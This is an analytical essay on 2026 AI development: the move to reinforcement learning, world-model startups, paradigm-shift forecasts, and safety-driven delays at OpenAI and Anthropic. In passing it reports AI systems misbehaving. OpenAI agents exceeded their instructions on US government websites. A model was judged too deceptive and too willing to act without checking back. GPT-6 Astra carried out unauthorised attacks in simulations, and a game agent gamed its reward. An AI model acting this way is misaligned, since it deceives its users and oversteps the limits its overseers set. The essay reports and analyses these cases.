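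OpenAI used reinforcement learning to turn GPT-4o into o1, released in September 2024, which improved most in fields where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and coding. In June 2025, laboratories still spent little on reinforcement learning compared with pre-training, according to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*. By January 2026, major gains were coming from using more computing power for it, Kourabi and Patel reported in *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026). In February 2026, Scale AI, which helps Google DeepMind, Meta and Apple train their models, was working mostly on reinforcement learning, according to Kantrowitz's *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (2026).

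The change came partly because of gains on work that programs can score, and partly because pre-training was running into limits. Developers had already collected much of the internet and digitised many books, so they couldn't keep multiplying the supply of human text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2020 to 2025 "the age of scaling" and says training has become so large that the field needs new research again. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes this remark and credits automatically scored reinforcement learning with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use.

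Few figures exist for reinforcement learning's share of training compute. The clearest comes from Cursor, a company that makes a programming assistant. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor increased reinforcement learning twentyfold for its Composer 1.5 model, and that this took more computing than pre-training the base model, so reinforcement learning used more than half of the total. Digital Applied, a marketing firm, believes the same is now true at the leading laboratories. That is less certain, because Cursor's model specialises in code, which programs can score easily.

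Final training runs use only a small part of OpenAI's research computing, and Epoch AI found the same at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. Even an exact figure for reinforcement learning's share of final runs would therefore describe only a small part of what developers spend. If a company spends $1 billion on research computing, 10% of it on final runs, and half of that on reinforcement learning, those runs include only $50 million of reinforcement learning. The earlier experiments could include several times as much.

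The shift is weaker evidence of demand for superhuman AI than it might seem, because much of this training is meant to make AI reliable at ordinary work, such as fixing code or operating a browser. Revenue from human-level AI was still small in late 2024, so it can't have started the shift, though later revenue rewarded the shift and helped pay for more training.

### Money for other methods

Some well-known researchers have left large AI companies because they think language models will never be enough. Several of them are building world models, which learn to predict how their surroundings change, often from video. The sums below are from Transformer's reporting.

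| Company | Founder | Raised | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver, who led DeepMind's reinforcement learning research | Over $1 billion | Superintelligence that learns from its own experience, without imitating human data |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist | Over $1 billion | World models that let an AI predict the results of its actions before it acts |
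| World Labs | Fei-Fei Li | $1 billion | World models, including interactive video |
| Odyssey | Oliver Cameron (co-founder) | $310 million | General-purpose world models |
| Unreasonable Labs | Yuan Cao (co-founder), formerly of DeepMind | $13.5 million | Language models combined with explicit symbolic reasoning, to produce new scientific hypotheses |

Together these companies have raised at least $3.3 billion. OpenAI's adjusted loss in the third quarter of 2026 alone was more than three times that amount, so investors were still putting far more money into the established approach.

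Only part of the $3.3 billion supports methods that worry safety researchers, and Silver's company is the clearest case. A world model that predicts video is closer to AlphaFold or the hurricane model than to a system that seeks rewards, though LeCun's plan also includes a component that learns from the consequences of its actions. In an early OpenAI experiment that illustrates the concern, agents rewarded for points in a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting them and never finished the race. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, told Transformer that an AI that learns only from its own experience would probably be harder to align than a language model, which picks up roughly normal human values from human writing. He thinks the world may have "dodged a bullet" when companies commercialised language models first.

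Silver's reasons fit the idea that a crowded market pushes newcomers towards something different. Silver wrote that language, video and code are already "in good hands", so his company can pursue what others neglect. Ineffable has no product and probably won't have one for some time. AMI Labs raised its money without a plan to earn revenue. Investors in these two companies seem to be paying for a chance at much larger returns later, as one would expect from Byrnes's argument about the market for new sciences.

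Some of the enthusiasm for alternatives to language models may be fashion. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted in March that within six months every company would call itself a world model company to raise money. There is also little evidence that the alternatives can do things language models can't. Unreasonable Labs says its system designed a strong, flexible and light sheet with a structure like a butterfly's wing. When two journalists from Transformer gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it produced a similar design that looked passable to them, though neither is an engineer.

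### Whether large companies will switch

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander answers people who think that AI as capable as a person is far off because it needs a new paradigm, meaning a basic method as different as the transformer was from earlier networks. (The transformer is the design behind today's language models.) Alexander replies that a new paradigm might come soon. The argument uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. As a formula, if the last breakthrough came T years ago, the chance of waiting more than t further years for the next is

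T / (T + t).

The transformer is nine years old, so there is an even chance of a comparable advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. Modern deep learning is 16 years old, so there is a 25% chance of an advance that large within about five years.

The same formula leaves a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for another advance like the transformer. The result depends heavily on what counts as a breakthrough. Alexander's list of landmarks ends with chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024, and if an advance of that size were enough, the median wait would be only two years. So the calculation is a good reason not to be sure there is plenty of time, but it is a poor forecast. Alexander expects progress to be faster than the formula suggests because there are more AI researchers than before and AI will soon help them.

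The second part of Alexander's argument is that leading laboratories won't risk pursuing new paradigms as long as larger language models keep getting better. If progress stalls, he expects them to spend a few confused months trying out the proposals they already have and then continue from where they left off. One reader replied on Astral Codex Ten that the companies are already working on every available approach, but agreed that they won't assign all their researchers to finding a new paradigm until scaling stops producing gains.

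Large companies' actions so far best fit this reader's version. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the transformer, to study new designs, and Google DeepMind is building world models. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. But these companies' main products are still language models.

The move to reinforcement learning is a useful precedent. It happened while gains from pre-training were slowing, as Alexander's argument would predict. But OpenAI released o1 about five months before GPT-4.5, so it didn't wait for customers to be disappointed by its older method.

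If Alexander is right, profitable language models delay the search for riskier methods but do not make it less likely. They could also make the eventual switch to those methods faster. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, and developers spent most of that time scaling up. The data centres now exist, and revenue from human-level AI has helped pay for them.

Another reader pointed out that a company has little reason to build a model that keeps learning after release if it replaces its models every couple of months. Each customer would need a separate copy, and when the model was next upgraded, they would lose what that copy had learned. Continual learning might become more attractive if the market became saturated and releases slowed.

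### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has held back its reinforcement learning work. In July 2026 it halted some of its work after a cyberattack on the AI startup Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's models. On 7 August it said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in a model called Astra, and slowed development until it had better safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the company's safety framework required the slowdown.

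OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned run on hold while it tested smaller ones. A new monitoring system adds about 20% to the cost of running the models it monitors. OpenAI says the security work caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

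In late September, OpenAI also paused training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. In one case, agents collected freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

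Days later the company cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and too willing to exceed its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had also become more persistent at finishing tasks, and *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) describes how hard it is to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. For example, a customer wants an agent to keep trying when a website fails to load, but not to break into the site.

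Fear of harm seems to have been the main cause of these decisions, since each followed an incident or a worrying test result, and the immediate commercial incentive was to release. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that users promised to switch to Anthropic and that the cancellation came a day before OpenAI's developer conference. But safety and sales don't always conflict, because an agent that deceives its users is also a worse product, and a company that sold one might lose more customers than it would by waiting a month.

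Regulation probably played a smaller part. California and the European Union already impose some duties on developers, but OpenAI (2026) says its internal practices go beyond them. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Political pressure may have mattered more than existing law, since AI executives were due to meet Trump the day after OpenAI announced the cancellation.

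After the cancellation, OpenAI kept the method and used the same base model for later versions, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It had already released GPT-6 Astra, which carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, according to a UK AI Security Institute report that Jackson cites. OpenAI was therefore willing to cancel a release, but doing so mainly delayed its progress rather than changing its direction.

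### Anthropic's delay and the waiting period

Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Neither measure followed an incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for slowing down enough to develop AI safely, but calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable".

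The company has moved dozens of technical staff from teams that make models more capable, including the reinforcement learning team, to safety and security work. More than 100 others are following. The company gives up more by moving these people than by publishing an essay, because they could otherwise have been improving the product.

Amodei also wants a law that makes companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait, as Parekh notes in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026), and may still use the model for safety and security research during that time.

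The research time a company loses by waiting for a new model depends on how much the model would speed up research. If it would make research 30% faster, the work the company does in 14 days with the old model would have taken 10.8 days with the new one, so the company loses only about three days. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, it would lose two to three weeks. If the new model tripled the speed of research, the company would lose more than nine days in a 14-day wait and two months in a 90-day wait. The rule therefore slows gradual progress only slightly, but it would greatly slow the sudden acceleration that Amodei fears.

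The six-week delay is a larger sacrifice. Amodei calls it "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, it has given up half of it.

There are also commercial reasons to want a slowdown. After Amodei's first essay in September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A leader can benefit from rules that stop everyone where they are, like the protected seller in the pricing example. But this motive explains the call for a law better than it explains a delay that binds only Anthropic. The day before Amodei announced that delay, Google DeepMind attributed a jump in Gemini's abilities to self-improvement.

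Amodei says caution can also help a company recruit. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If so, competition for researchers offsets some of the pressure to race. Amodei is describing his own company's strategy, though, and gives no figures for how often this happens.

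Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the announcement, after falling below their initial price of $83 the week before. One morning's trading is weak evidence that investors accepted the decision, and Jackson saw signs in September that they were reacting badly to safety concerns. The two companies' finances are more informative. Anthropic was making an adjusted profit and OpenAI a large loss, yet both held models back. Profits may make a delay easier to afford, but they don't seem to be necessary.

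No law required Anthropic to do any of this, but it may have expected one because calls for restrictions were growing and the balance of power in Washington was about to change (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A company that has already taken precautions gains if its rivals must take them too.

### Keeping models inside the company

Some employees want to go further. Citing more than two dozen sources, Mills reported on 24 November in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. According to Faisal's summary, *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (2026), staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, sell narrower products with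 limited access, or stop training more powerful models. Neither company had announced a plan to do any of these.

These options would affect incentives very differently. A company that stopped training would give up the riskier method. A company that kept its best model internal could continue to sell human-level services while using that model to improve its next products. It would lose some sales, but the model's help with research may be worth more. Outsiders would also know less about the risks. Anthropic says that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Amodei's waiting period would slow this internal use, and it applies even if nobody outside the company ever uses the model.

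The debate is good evidence that people who know the systems well sincerely fear harm, because most of them have a financial reason to play the danger down. Their jobs and often their shares depend on the companies' success. The debate is weaker evidence of what the companies will do, because the most worried staff are also the most likely to talk to a journalist.

OpenAI has since proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards work before passing each limit, and the limits would rise as safety improved. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that the company wants shared rules because a laboratory that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. The pricing example has the same problem, since a charge on the riskier method works only if every developer pays it.

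One of the proposed measures is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. It is e raised to the average penalty used in pre-training, so a model that always gave the correct next word a probability of 20% would have a perplexity of 5. Perplexity tracks progress in imitation well, but it could miss much of what a model gains from reinforcement learning. A model might learn by trial and error to break into computer networks without getting any better at predicting text. OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests, which would have to detect such abilities.
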